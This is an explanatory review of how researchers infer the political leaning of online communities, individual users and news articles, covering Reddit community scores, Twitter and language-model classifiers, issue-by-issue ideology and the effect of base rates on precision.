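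### A correct average and sixty wrong labels

Even a perfectly measured community average can be a poor guide to the members' positions. In a hypothetical subreddit of 100 members, forty have a true position of −2 and sixty have a true position of 1, on a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). The average is (−80 + 60) ÷ 100 = −0.2, so the community is correctly described as slightly left of center. But labeling every member "left" would be wrong for the sixty who are on the right.

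Another subreddit could have the same average with twenty members at −1 and eighty at 0. The label "left" would be wrong for the eighty, but none of them would be on the right. The average alone doesn't show which case applies. Treating a fact about a group as a fact about each of its members is what social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

In the survey of r/politics, most members were liberal, so "liberal" is a fair description of the group, but it would be wrong for 41.4% of the people surveyed. A classifier that learned to label all of those people "liberal" would still have an accuracy of 100% if the test used the labels they inherited from the subreddit as its reference.

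### Politics outside the political subreddits

A person's comments in political subreddits may also be a small part of what they write about politics. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, examined 2.8 billion comments from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that 49.26% (±3.59 percentage points) of political discussion on Reddit takes place in subreddits where less than a quarter of the discussion is political. Most of this discussion is spread over many small communities rather than a few giant ones.

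The researchers couldn't read billions of comments, so they trained a program to distinguish comments in political subreddits from those elsewhere. They then had three people judge each of 10,000 comments and used the results to correct the program's estimates. The judges often disagreed about what counts as political (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55), and the definition was broad enough to include school board disputes and neighborhood crime watches. A narrower definition might give a different share.

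Studies that use only political subreddits can therefore miss about half of the political talk, and they can't label people who argue about politics only in a gaming or sports forum. In the data Xia and colleagues collected for 2018, only 37% of people who commented in r/news, a large general news forum, received a left or right label. The share might have been higher if the method had used the text of their comments, but leaving people unlabeled is better than guessing.

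### What community scores are good for

Researchers who use community scores can reply that many of these objections concern individuals, whom a map of Reddit doesn't need to classify. Waller and Anderson say that their scores measure social associations, not individual characteristics. If the question is where political discussion takes place, it doesn't matter that some commenters in a right-wing community are liberals.

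The maps can be very informative. Waller and Anderson found that people who commented in left-wing political communities made 44% of their political comments there, although those communities hosted only 8% of all political comments. For right-wing communities, the figures were 62% and 16%. They also found that political discussion moved sharply toward more extreme communities in 2016. Communities at least three standard deviations from the mean hosted 2.8% of political comments in January 2015 and 24.8% by November 2016. The shift happened entirely on the right, and people new to political discussion on Reddit contributed disproportionately to it.

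Each community has one fixed score for all fourteen years, so these results depend on that score being roughly right throughout. If r/politics had moved left during that time, its score would have stayed the same.

Waller and Anderson conclude that individual polarization is rare. Before 2016, no more than 3.3% of users moved at least one standard deviation toward an extreme within a year, and the figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. But a user's score depends only on how their comments are divided among communities, so someone who stayed in r/politics while becoming much more radical would keep the same score. The data show that few users moved to more partisan communities, but they are weaker evidence about whether users' views changed.

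## How well models infer the politics of individual authors

Researchers can infer a person's politics from the words and hashtags in their posts, the accounts they follow, the posts they share and the news outlets they link to, rather than from the communities they visit. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen such methods, with reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. These figures are a poor guide to which method is best, because nearly every team tested its method on a different set of people.

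No company publishes political ratings of private citizens, so researchers take their reference labels from whatever people have revealed.

| Source of the reference label | What it describes | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Office held | The party of an elected politician | Everyone else |
| Profile statement | What people announce about themselves | People who leave politics out of their profiles |
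| Accounts followed | Which politicians someone follows | People who follow both sides or neither |
| Community membership | Where someone comments | People who avoid partisan communities |
| Outside judges | What readers infer from the posts | People whose posts show no politics |
| Voter registration | The party on an official record | People registered without a party, or whom researchers can't match to an account |
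| Survey answer | How people describe themselves when asked | People who don't take surveys or won't share their account name |

The labels should also come from information that the classifier isn't given. Pelrine and colleagues had political science students label people from their Twitter profiles, then kept the profiles out of the classifiers' input. Otherwise a classifier could have scored well just by finding the word "Republican" in a profile.

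### Politicians, declared partisans and modest users

Cohen and Ruths argued in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013) that the high accuracies in earlier work, including some of their own, came from testing on people unusually easy to classify. To test this, they built three groups of American Twitter users and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user in May 2012.

The first group was 397 governors, senators and representatives, whose party is public. The second was 1,837 people whose profiles declared a party or ideology. The researchers read these profiles to remove misleading ones, such as one that read "Can't stand liberals!"

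To build the third group, which they call politically modest, Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 American users whose profiles mentioned no party. They looked for up to ten tweets from each user with a political hashtag that politicians of both parties used about equally. Partisan hashtags would have filled the group with easy cases. For each of 1,500 users, five crowd workers then read the tweets and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user stayed in the group if at least three workers chose the same party. Cohen and Ruths give the size of the final group as 327 in one place and 262 in another, both only about 3% of the original 10,000.

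The researchers trained a separate classifier on each group, using words, hashtags and patterns of activity. They trained it on nine tenths of the group and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth held out each time until they had tested everyone.

| Group | Accuracy | Always choosing the larger party |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 51% |
| Declared partisans | 84% | 53% |
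| Modest users | 68% | 60% |

The baselines in the last column are calculated from the numbers of Republicans and Democrats in each group, assuming the modest group has 262 people. The decline is even larger relative to these baselines, which the classifier beat by 40 points for politicians but by only 8 for modest users. The sampling error for the modest group is about 6 points either way.

Modest users are harder to classify because the Republicans and Democrats among them write about many of the same topics. The topics typical of each party overlapped by 37% among politicians and by 61% among modest users. The hashtag #obama ranked first among politicians but 568th among modest users.

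Cohen and Ruths also tested each classifier on the other two groups. They don't say whether the rows or the columns of their table show the training group, so the table below follows the usual convention of putting it in the rows.

| Trained on | Tested on politicians | Tested on declared partisans | Tested on modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
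| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 11%, rather than the table's 66%, for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on modest users. The paper also reports that classifiers did worse than random guessing on unfamiliar groups, though no figure in the table is below 54%. The table is more believable because, with only two parties to choose from, a classifier that was right 11% of the time would be right 89% of the time if someone reversed its answers.

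For modest users, the choice of training group made almost no difference, since the three scores are within 3 points of each other. Their tweets may contain too little political information, or too many of their labels may be wrong. A training set larger than 262 people might also have raised the scores.

The 68% could overstate or understate accuracy for ordinary users. The group included only modest users whom strangers could assign to a party from ten tweets, which left out the people who are hardest to classify and may have raised the figure. But when the strangers guessed wrong, a correct classification was counted as an error, which may have lowered it.

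### What happens to moderates

In a survey, people can report their own politics, so strangers don't have to guess. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues paid 3,938 Americans to give their Twitter names and place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They dropped the 399 people who answered "apathetic" or "other". For comparison, they collected 13,651 users who followed all of four prominent politicians from one side and none of four from the other, much as earlier studies had found partisans.

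They then trained classifiers to separate pairs of groups by their use of political words. The table gives the AUC for each pair, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Groups to separate | AUC |
|---|---|
| Followers of four conservative politicians and of four liberal ones | 0.972 |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.785 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.679 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.590 |

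Given one moderate conservative and one moderate liberal, the program would correctly tell which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A study that tested only on followers of politicians would have reported a nearly perfect classifier.

The table leaves out people in the exact middle of the seven-point scale, who also wrote the least about politics. Political words made up 0.36% of what they posted, compared with 0.76% for people at either end of the scale and almost 3% for the followers of politicians. The best accuracy for a program choosing among all seven positions was 27.6%, compared with 19.6% for always giving the most common answer. Most errors by a simpler version were only one step away on the scale, so the low accuracy is less bad than it sounds.

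Survey labels have their own weaknesses. About two thirds of the participants were women, and all had agreed to share their account names for a small payment. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Fagni and Cresci, 2022) also cites research showing that different people attach different meanings to "left" and "right". Two people with the same views could therefore choose different points on the scale, and no classifier could match both except by luck.

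### Language models and the effect of more text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on users of two websites. On Debate.org, where people argue for or against a proposition, 3,511 users, about 8% of the site's debaters, had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats.

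Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues took 1,000 commenters from r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, excluding anyone whose comments there had a negative average score. They labeled each person with the community's party, then collected up to 100 of that person's recent comments from elsewhere on Reddit.

The models received one text at a time, either a person's arguments from one debate or their comments in one subreddit. For each text, they output "Republican" or "Democratic" and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The most successful method for combining one person's results took a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence ratings.

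| What GPT-4o's answer is based on | Macro F1, Debate.org | Macro F1, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on a general topic | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's texts on general topics, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so a single text on a general topic gives the model only a little information. Combining texts helps because some errors cancel out. If each answer were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 5 answers would be right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 would be right 85%. Reddit users contributed about 23 texts on average and Debate.org users about 6, which may explain why combining texts helped more on Reddit.

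A supplementary test, which scored five parts of the data separately, supports this explanation. The combined Reddit score on general topics fell from 0.799 to 0.689, while the score for single texts stayed at 0.606. The combined score therefore probably fell because each part contained fewer texts per person. This means someone who has posted only a few times is harder to classify than the 0.799 score suggests.

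GPT-4o's advantage over older methods was small on single texts. On general debate topics, a simple word-count model scored 0.612, almost the same as GPT-4o. The simple model's score may be inflated, because the researchers seem to have split the data by text, so other arguments by the same person could appear in its training data. The model could then learn a person's writing habits, much as news classifiers learn an outlet's house style. When the researchers kept at most ten texts per person, the simple model fell to 0.577 while GPT-4o rose slightly to 0.628.

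The Reddit scores apply to people who comment in a party's own community without being voted down there. Most Reddit users never do this, and those who do probably reveal more of their politics elsewhere on the site too. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments and guessed each commenter's party, and their majority guess matched the community in 92% of cases. But the comments came from r/Conservative and r/democrats themselves, and the researchers also saw the post titles. The result shows that the two communities are easy to tell apart, but it is weaker evidence of each commenter's party.

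### Politics in posts about other things

The scores on general topics are partly due to political texts that were counted as general, so they are weaker evidence that people reveal their politics even when they write about something else. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort subreddits into 23 topics based on their descriptions, and counted everything outside the politics category as general. GPT-4o put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/AskLibertarians under philosophy and r/climateskeptics under science.

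Some of the general texts were political, so the researchers trained a filter to remove them and repeated the test on half of the users. GPT-4o's combined score was 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. The Reddit filter was not very good (macro F1 of 0.673), so 0.722 may be too high for text with no politics in it, though that score is still well above guessing.

Models infer an author's politics better from texts on some subjects than on others. On Debate.org, texts about religion had a combined score of 0.742, nearly as high as texts about politics. Texts about science and health scored just under 0.7, and those about sports, music, fashion and movies scored lower. The model was also more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift, both now associated with political sides in the United States.

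These associations only weakly predict any one person's politics. In the survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, the words that best distinguished very conservative users from very liberal ones were religious, such as "god", "pray" and "blessed". Use of these words correlated with being very conservative at only about 0.25, so a classifier that relies on them will mislabel many devout liberals.

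British data give a similar result. Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, found 1,760 Twitter users who had shared results from online quizzes that match voters to parties. They labeled each user left or right according to whether the user matched Labour or the Conservatives more closely, and separated tweets containing any of 433 political terms from the rest. On a balanced test, F1 was 0.81 for the political tweets and 0.70 for the others.

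The researchers also reported an F1 of 0.90 from non-political tweets alone, but only by leaving 56% of people unlabeled. The test set had about 146 people, so the 0.90 describes roughly 64 of them. The researchers chose the confidence threshold to reach 0.90 on this test set, and the same threshold might do worse on new people. For most of the unlabeled people, the classifier assigned the likelier side a probability between 0.50 and 0.51.

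### Words compared with connections

The accounts a person follows can reveal their politics even if they never write about politics. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) describes a common method, which starts with a table of users and the political figures they follow. A statistical procedure then places users who follow similar figures close together on a line. Users who follow many Democratic politicians, or accounts that liberals tend to follow, end up at the liberal end.

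Pelrine and colleagues tested many methods on the same people, which makes their comparison fairer than most. The 2022 version of *Party Prediction for Twitter* reports results for 687 users who had every kind of data and political keywords in their profiles. It also reports results for each method on users who had the kind of data that method requires, whether or not they had the other kinds.

| Information used | Accuracy, users with every kind of data | Accuracy, users with this kind of data | Share of users covered |
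|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, read by a language model | 89.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Counts of political words | 85.9% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Accounts followed | 89.5% | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| Retweets | 89.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Mentions of other users | 80.4% | 74.8% | 90.2% |

Text and connections worked about equally well when both were plentiful, and combining several kinds of connection raised the best score only to 90.0%. Mentions did worse than retweets, probably because people often mention opponents to argue with them.

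A classifier trained only on politicians' connections also performed better on the public than Cohen and Ruths's results would suggest. It reached 83.6%, compared with 90.3% for one trained on the public's connections. The two studies used different people and labels, though, so the type of information may not be the only reason for the difference.

Connections can also be sparse or misleading. Fagni and Cresci point out that some accounts follow almost no one, and that journalists may avoid following others so that they look neutral. Following a politician doesn't always mean supporting them. *When Follow is Just One Click Away* (2017) found that 92% of the 15.5 million people who followed candidates in the 2016 US presidential race followed only one party's candidates, but that 92% includes everyone who followed just one candidate. The paper states that its groups reflect following, not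 party affiliation.

A single left-right scale also suits the United States better than countries with many parties. When Fagni and Cresci classified Italian Twitter users from their posts, they matched 77% of the labels for three political blocs but 43% for eight parties.

### From known partisans to everyone else

Many of these studies test a program on people whose side is already known, often with similar numbers from each side. In real use, the program is also applied to people who rarely discuss politics, hold mixed views or support neither party. Suppose that of 1,000 accounts, 200 belong to declared partisans, 500 to modest users and 300 to people with no leaning. Cohen and Ruths found accuracies of 84% for declared partisans and 68% for modest users. At those rates, a program that classifies every account as Republican or Democrat would correctly label 168 of the partisans and 340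 of the modest users. It would be wrong about all 300 others, so its overall accuracy would be 51%, compared with 84% in a study of declared partisans alone.

Studies remove people who fit neither party because a two-party test has no correct answer for them. Pelrine and colleagues dropped 70 profiles that their labelers couldn't assign to a party, some of them apolitical or independent. But 45% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 they were independents, though many independents lean toward a party.

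Testing a classifier on equal numbers of left- and right-leaning people can also mislead. In Kurnaz and Hale's full sample, 79% of people leaned left, so always answering "left" would be right 79% of the time, compared with 50% in their balanced test. A classifier that labeled 75% of each side correctly would look useful in the balanced test but would do worse in the full sample than always answering "left".

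Researchers can use voter records to test models on people who haven't advertised their politics. Pelrine and colleagues matched Twitter users to public registration records by name and county, and tested connection-based methods on 280 of them. Accuracy was between 75% and 82%, lower than the best methods achieved on people with political profiles. Some of the drop could come from wrong matches or outdated registrations. The test included only users who were active in several ways, so people who seldom post could be even harder to classify.

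### What newer models change

Language models have made this kind of inference much easier. GPT-4o classified Debate.org and Reddit users without labeled examples, and a model with web access may not need to be given the posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, only the account names of 1,384 people in several countries who had answered a 2018 survey.

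Politics was harder to infer than age, gender or social class. With three possible answers, o3 didn't exceed 50% accuracy. GPT-4o did, but it was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. The researchers compare these scores with random guessing, which would give 33%. That baseline may be too low, because they counted "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" people as moderates. This probably made moderates the largest group, so always answering "moderate" might have been more accurate than either model.

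Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 fictional accounts, and the platform suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models still gave each suspended account a political label. Their accuracy on these accounts was not significantly different from their accuracy on the readable accounts, but with so few accounts the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

Published tests on individual authors seem to include no model newer than o3, and today's much stronger models may well find clues that the tested models missed. Testing them still requires reliable labels for people who don't advertise their politics, which a better model doesn't provide. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-4B, to label Reddit posters as liberal, centrist or conservative, and kept only the posts on which both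 models agreed. This removes many doubtful cases, but it also favors authors whose politics are easy to see and can't remove errors that both models share.

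## Articles, posts and people that do not fit one label

A program can classify news articles accurately without reading them by giving each article its outlet's label. If we accept Baly and colleagues' labels, this rule is right on 33,657 of 34,737 articles, or 96.9%. It is wrong on the other 1,080 because their labels differ from their outlets'.

Volf and Simko cite the 3.11% mismatch as acceptable and use it to justify datasets that label articles by outlet. That is reasonable for a program that only has to be right about most articles. But someone who wants to know whether a newspaper ever publishes the other side needs to find the 1,080 mismatched articles, which outlet labels cannot identify.

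A program that finds the exceptions can still score lower than the rule. If it labels all 1,080 correctly but gets 4% of the remaining articles wrong, it makes about 1,346 errors and its accuracy is 96.1%, slightly below the rule's. Baly and colleagues don't report accuracy on the exceptions separately. If exceptions are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, only about 37 of its 1,200 articles are exceptions, so getting all of them right instead of all wrong would raise accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

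### Where the errors come from

Suppose a left-leaning newspaper publishes a guest column against gun control. Researchers who give every article its outlet's label will mark the column "left", so the label is wrong before any program processes the text. If the column is in the training data, it trains the program to classify such arguments as left-wing.

A classifier can mislabel a news report because of the people it quotes. If a report on a strike gives union leaders six paragraphs and the company one, a program that treats all the words alike will count the union's language as the reporter's and label the report "left". To prevent this, the prompt in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* instructs the model to ignore viewpoints that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". This works when the reporter quotes fairly, but reporters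 can also slant a story by choosing whom to quote, and a model that follows the instruction strictly would label that story "center".

Sarcasm can cause both programs and people to misclassify a post. Chatterjee and Bauer give the example of a tweet about paid parental leave that continues "WHEN WILL THIS MADNESS STOP" and ends with a hashtag calling feminism cruel. The reference label is "against" feminism, but RoBERTa classified the tweet as "favor". The tweet also makes sense as a joke by a feminist pretending to be outraged by a popular benefit. If so, RoBERTa's classification was right and the reference label is wrong. In their other example, a feminist complains that people can't understand feminism even when someone explains it calmly. RoBERTa classified this tweet as "against", probably because of its negative tone.

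Criticism of one's own party causes a similar error. A socialist who attacks Democratic leaders for protecting the banks is criticizing them from the left, but a program that treats hostility to Democrats as a sign of conservatism will label the criticism "right".

A program that relies on where people post can label a conservative "left" for joining a liberal forum to argue with its members, even when researchers leave out downvoted comments. A guest columnist can be mislabeled in a similar way if the program relies on the outlet. Researchers could check for the forum error by testing a method only on people whose survey answers contradict their community's label, but no one seems to have published such a test.

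People's political views also change. Suppose someone wrote 300 left-wing posts up to 2018 and has written 100 right-wing ones since. With left as −1 and right as 1, the average is (−300 + 100) ÷ 400 = −0.5, so a program that averages all the posts would still label this person left. Using only recent posts would fix this but would leave less text to classify. People can also switch parties without changing their views, for example because the candidates have changed.

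Overall scores can hide the direction of such errors as well as their number. Chatterjee and Bauer compared two versions of a model that detects whether tweets favor or oppose feminism, Hillary Clinton and three other targets. One version had extra training on articles' themes and tone.

| Tweets about five targets | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 for "favor" and "against" | 70.3 | 71.5 |
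| All reversals | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Supporters labeled as opponents | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Opponents labeled as supporters | 12.8% | 15.2% |

The first two rows are nearly the same for both versions. But the version with extra training would probably count more supporters in the same tweets, because it misses fewer of them and wrongly labels more other people as supporters. These figures average only three training runs, so the differences could partly be chance.

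### A classifier built for opinion pieces

In *POLOR*, Jararweh and Mueen (2024) tried to use outlet labels to train a program that would still recognize when an opinion piece contradicts its outlet's political leaning. They trained it on 263 articles from seven American news organizations about either the murder of Ahmaud Arbery or the shootings by Kyle Rittenhouse, two criminal cases that divided the press. They gave each article its outlet's AllSides label, reduced to liberal or conservative.

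Their model, POLOR, adapts the triplet method that Baly and colleagues used, but works on sentences. For each anchor sentence, it draws five sentences with the same label from other outlets and five with the opposite label. It then compares the anchor with them in two ways. The first turns each group of five into a weighted average, with more weight on the sentences most relevant to the anchor, and moves the anchor toward the average with its own label. The second ignores the labels, presumably because an outlet's label may be wrong for a particular sentence. It pools all ten sentences, moves the anchor away from the nearest and pulls it toward the farthest. The full training objective is

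L = 0.14 × L₁ + 0.16 × L₂ + 0.70 × L₃

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses from the two comparisons and L₃ is the ordinary error in predicting the outlet's label. Most of the weight is therefore still on matching the outlet.

The test used 39 opinion articles about the same two cases from the Boston Globe, the Philadelphia Tribune and the Wall Street Journal, none of which was in the training data. Three crowd workers labeled each paragraph without seeing its source, and each article took the label given to most of its paragraphs, which made 22 liberal and 17 conservative. POLOR matched 74% of these labels, with a macro F1 of 0.74. BERT with ordinary training matched 62%, with a macro F1 of 0.61. Always answering "liberal" would match 56%.

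POLOR classified only five more articles correctly than BERT, and the test is so small that the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The result also depends heavily on the settings. When Jararweh and Mueen raised the weight on the second comparison from 0.157 to 0.177, accuracy fell from 74% to 56%, no better than always answering "liberal".

The workers' labels suggest that outlet labels fit opinion pieces badly. Among the paragraphs they labeled liberal or conservative, 20 of the 55 from the Wall Street Journal were labeled liberal, and 67 of the 150 from the Boston Globe were labeled conservative. However, the workers were told to choose "neutral" only if they were completely unsure, so some paragraphs that take no side probably received a political label.

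In a larger test, Jararweh and Mueen compared the output of the classifier POLOR with both outlet labels and crowd workers' labels. They used 6,089 articles from 2013 that the workers had rated for an earlier study by Budak, Goel and Rao. They trained POLOR on outlet labels for 70% of the articles and tested it on 913 others. It matched 91% of the outlet labels but only 68% of the workers' labels.

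If both scores come from the same predictions, we can use them to estimate how POLOR did on the articles where the worker's label differed from the outlet's. With only two possible labels, each prediction on these articles must match one and miss the other. The 23-point gap between the scores can come only from these articles, so they make up at least 23% of the test set. They make up at most 41%, which would mean that POLOR was correct on every article where the two labels agreed. Within that range, POLOR matched the outlet's label on 78% to 100% of the disputed articles and the worker's on at most 22%, whereas random guessing would match the worker's on about half.

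Of the tests in these studies, this calculation comes closest to using only items that contradict their outlet, and the result is very poor. But the workers' labels may be partly at fault. Workers had rated how favorable each article was to each party, and Jararweh and Mueen counted an article as conservative if it was more favorable to Republicans. A factual report on a Democratic scandal would therefore often count as conservative, whoever published it. The main topic of 511 of the 6,089 articles was a Democratic scandal. Knowing the source may also have influenced the workers' ratings. In the original study, one of each article's two raters saw the outlet's name and the other did not. Boxell and colleagues checked their own classifier using only scores from raters who had not seen the name, and future tests should do the same.

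### One line for many issues

Some people and columns have no correct label on a single left-right line. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse used "constraint" to mean how strongly a person's view on one issue is tied to their views on others. According to *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025), he concluded that a single liberal-conservative line did not structure most Americans' views. *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* notes that many political scientists now separate at least economic from social views.

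Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked Americans to choose among seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues. Option 3 was the typical position of Democratic politicians, option 5 was the typical position of Republican politicians, and option 4 was between them. Options 1 and 2 were further left than most Democratic politicians, and options 6 and 7 were further right than most Republican ones. Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* gives a legal maximum income and a ban on selling birth control pills as examples of such extreme policies.

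Consider three imaginary people who answer four of these questions.

| | Taxes | Health care | Immigration | Contraception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Voter B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Legislator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both voters average 4, so both are labeled "center", although voter A holds the most extreme view available on every issue. Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse because they record only which side a person takes. All four of the legislator's answers are then conservative, so the legislator looks as conservative as possible, while voter A, with two answers on each side, looks moderate.

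People like voter A seem to be common. On the typical issue, about 45% of answers in Broockman's survey were 1, 2, 6 or 7, and only 18% were 4. People with scores in the middle of a standard ideology scale were no more likely to support moderate policies than people at its ends.

People seem to hold lasting views on particular issues that a general label can't predict. To test whether careless survey answers were instead hiding a single underlying ideology, Broockman asked 515 people the same questions twice, about two months apart. Carelessness should weaken the correlation between answers to the same question as much as the correlation between answers on different issues, but the average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different ones.

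*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) is more favorable to placing people on a single left-right line. The researchers argue that real centrists give a predictable mix of liberal and conservative answers. For example, if a survey asks whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15, centrists reject both. The researchers looked for such patterns in the responses of 285,485 Americans, most of whom answered at least 20 policy questions. They estimated that a single line best describes the views of 72.8%, that 20.7% have real but idiosyncratic views, and that 6.5% answer as if at random.

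Broockman and Lauderdale object that the method classifies people as fitting the line too easily. A person in the first group can be anywhere along the line, but everyone in the idiosyncratic group must have the same probability of answering yes to a given question. Someone who is liberal on economics and conservative on social issues therefore can't share that group with someone who has the opposite combination, and the method will usually place one of them near the middle of the line. Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 areas were unrelated, and the method classified 75% of them as fitting the line and 44% as moderates.

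So the 72.8% can't show that one label suits most Americans, but real moderates may still be fairly common. On questions that Fowler and colleagues had not used to fit the model, the people classified as moderates took unpopular positions much less often than liberals and conservatives did. That would be surprising if most of these moderates resembled voter A.

A newer survey that doesn't depend on that method suggests that both kinds of moderate exist but mixed views are more typical. Sabin-Miller and colleagues asked 508 Americans to place themselves on a left-right scale, first in general and then on 13 issues. People near the middle of the general scale varied more from issue to issue than people near the ends, and simulations showed that the limits of the scale couldn't explain the difference.

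One line describes politicians much better than it describes the public. Broockman gave his questions to an unrepresentative group of state legislators and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their answers, compared with 59% for the public. He warns that such figures may be too high, and Broockman and Lauderdale put the public's figure at only about 30%. Chris Tausanovitch, one of Fowler's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times (*Political moderates are having their moment*, 2022) that the space between left and right is empty among elected officials, whereas the middle is the most common position among the public.

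A single label may therefore be enough for a politician, if the question is which side they usually take and not how extreme their policies are. It may also suit much political news, since reporters often cover what politicians say and do. It is less reliable for readers, or for a columnist with views like voter A's.

### Four kinds of "center"

"Center" can mean that a text is balanced, centrist, mixed or non-political. Each meaning invites a different mistake.

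| Kind of "center" | Example | What someone might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | A report that gives supporters and opponents of a tax cut equal space | The reporter wants a compromise |
| Centrist | An editorial in favor of half the proposed tax cut | The editorial takes no position |
| Mixed | A column for higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion | The columnist has mild views |
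| Non-political | A recipe for tomato soup | The outlet covers politics fairly |

If the share of a newspaper's articles labeled "center" rises from 40% to 60%, its political coverage may have become more balanced, or it may be publishing more nonpolitical articles, such as recipes, that the classifier also labels "center".

A "neutral" or "center" label can also reflect doubt about how to classify a text. In the POLOR data, three workers gave three different labels to each of ten paragraphs, and the researchers marked all ten "neutral". Language models that output "center" too often may also be doing so when the classification is uncertain. The label therefore doesn't distinguish texts that readers disagree about from texts they agree are neutral.

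Non-political texts are the easiest to separate, because a program can decide whether a text is political before deciding which way it leans. Volf and Simko did this after noticing that their best detector of political text worked well on every dataset except a collection of news articles with left-right labels. They had assumed that all of these articles were political, but concluded that many weren't and used the detector to remove them.

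### Labels for each issue, or no label

A column that supports higher taxes and an abortion ban can be labeled liberal on economics and conservative on social issues. *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* uses this approach. Its annotators label every paragraph of a news article liberal, conservative or neutral on each of three dimensions: economic, social and foreign. The researchers had planned only the first two, but added the third after a trial on 300 articles showed that using two mixed up the domestic economy with foreign trade.

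More labels mean more work for annotators and fewer examples of each label for a program to learn from. Chatterjee and Bauer tested RoBERTa on tweets labeled left, center or right on up to twelve facets of politics, such as diplomatic strategy and the use of military force. Its macro F1 was 50.7, and it gave the opposite label to 33% of the tweets that leaned left or right. On facets absent from its training data, macro F1 fell to 27.5 and the share given the opposite label rose to 62%.

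Random guessing between left and right would have reversed about half of these tweets. The 62% reversal rate therefore suggests that what the model learned about left and right on some issues was misleading on others, as one would expect if a single left-right scale doesn't fit every issue. The evidence is weak because the reversal rate varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 16 points. An unequal number of left and right tweets could also push the rate above half.

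Even separate labels can't capture every difference in people's political views. Broockman suggests that Americans' policy views may have hundreds of dimensions, since one person may favor public health care after a bad experience with an insurer, while another opposes gay marriage for religious reasons. A news app can't show hundreds of labels, so its designers must decide which differences matter to readers.

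Jararweh and Mueen suggest replacing labels with probabilities. This would at least identify doubtful cases, but a column with a 50% probability of being liberal could be mixed, balanced or hard for the program to interpret.

A program can also abstain, giving no label when it isn't confident. This usually raises accuracy on the items it does label, but the items it skips are rarely a random selection. In a forum with 300 members on the left, 300 on the right and 400 with mixed views, a program could label the first 600 correctly, abstain on the rest and make no errors. But a chart of its labels would show a forum split evenly between left and right, unless it also included the 400 unlabeled members.

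Letting a classifier abstain helps only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A classifier that has learned to recognize an outlet may label a guest column instead of abstaining, even if the column contradicts the outlet's politics, because the outlet's usual newsletter notice at the end makes its confidence high.

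## What an accuracy figure implies about one item or a whole collection

Suppose a program flags 90% of far-right posts (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 90% of other posts unflagged (its specificity). Its accuracy is then 90% in any collection. But the chance that a flagged post is far-right depends on the base rate, the share of posts in the collection that are far-right.

In a forum where the base rate is 5%, 1,000 posts include 50 far-right ones and 950 others. The program flags 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged posts, or 32%, are far-right. In general,

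precision = s × b ÷ (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all posts that the program flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Share of posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 26% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 14% |
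| 1% | 90% | 8% | 11% |

On a test with equal numbers of far-right and other posts, the program's precision would be 90%, but that figure is a poor guide to its precision on the forum. To reach 90% precision on the forum with the same sensitivity, the program would need a specificity of about 99.5%. It is much better at ruling posts out, since only 5 of the 860 unflagged posts are far-right.

The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same everywhere, which may not be true. Cohen and Ruths found much lower accuracy for politically modest users than for politicians, so a program tested on obvious cases could do worse than the table suggests.

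### From single labels to totals

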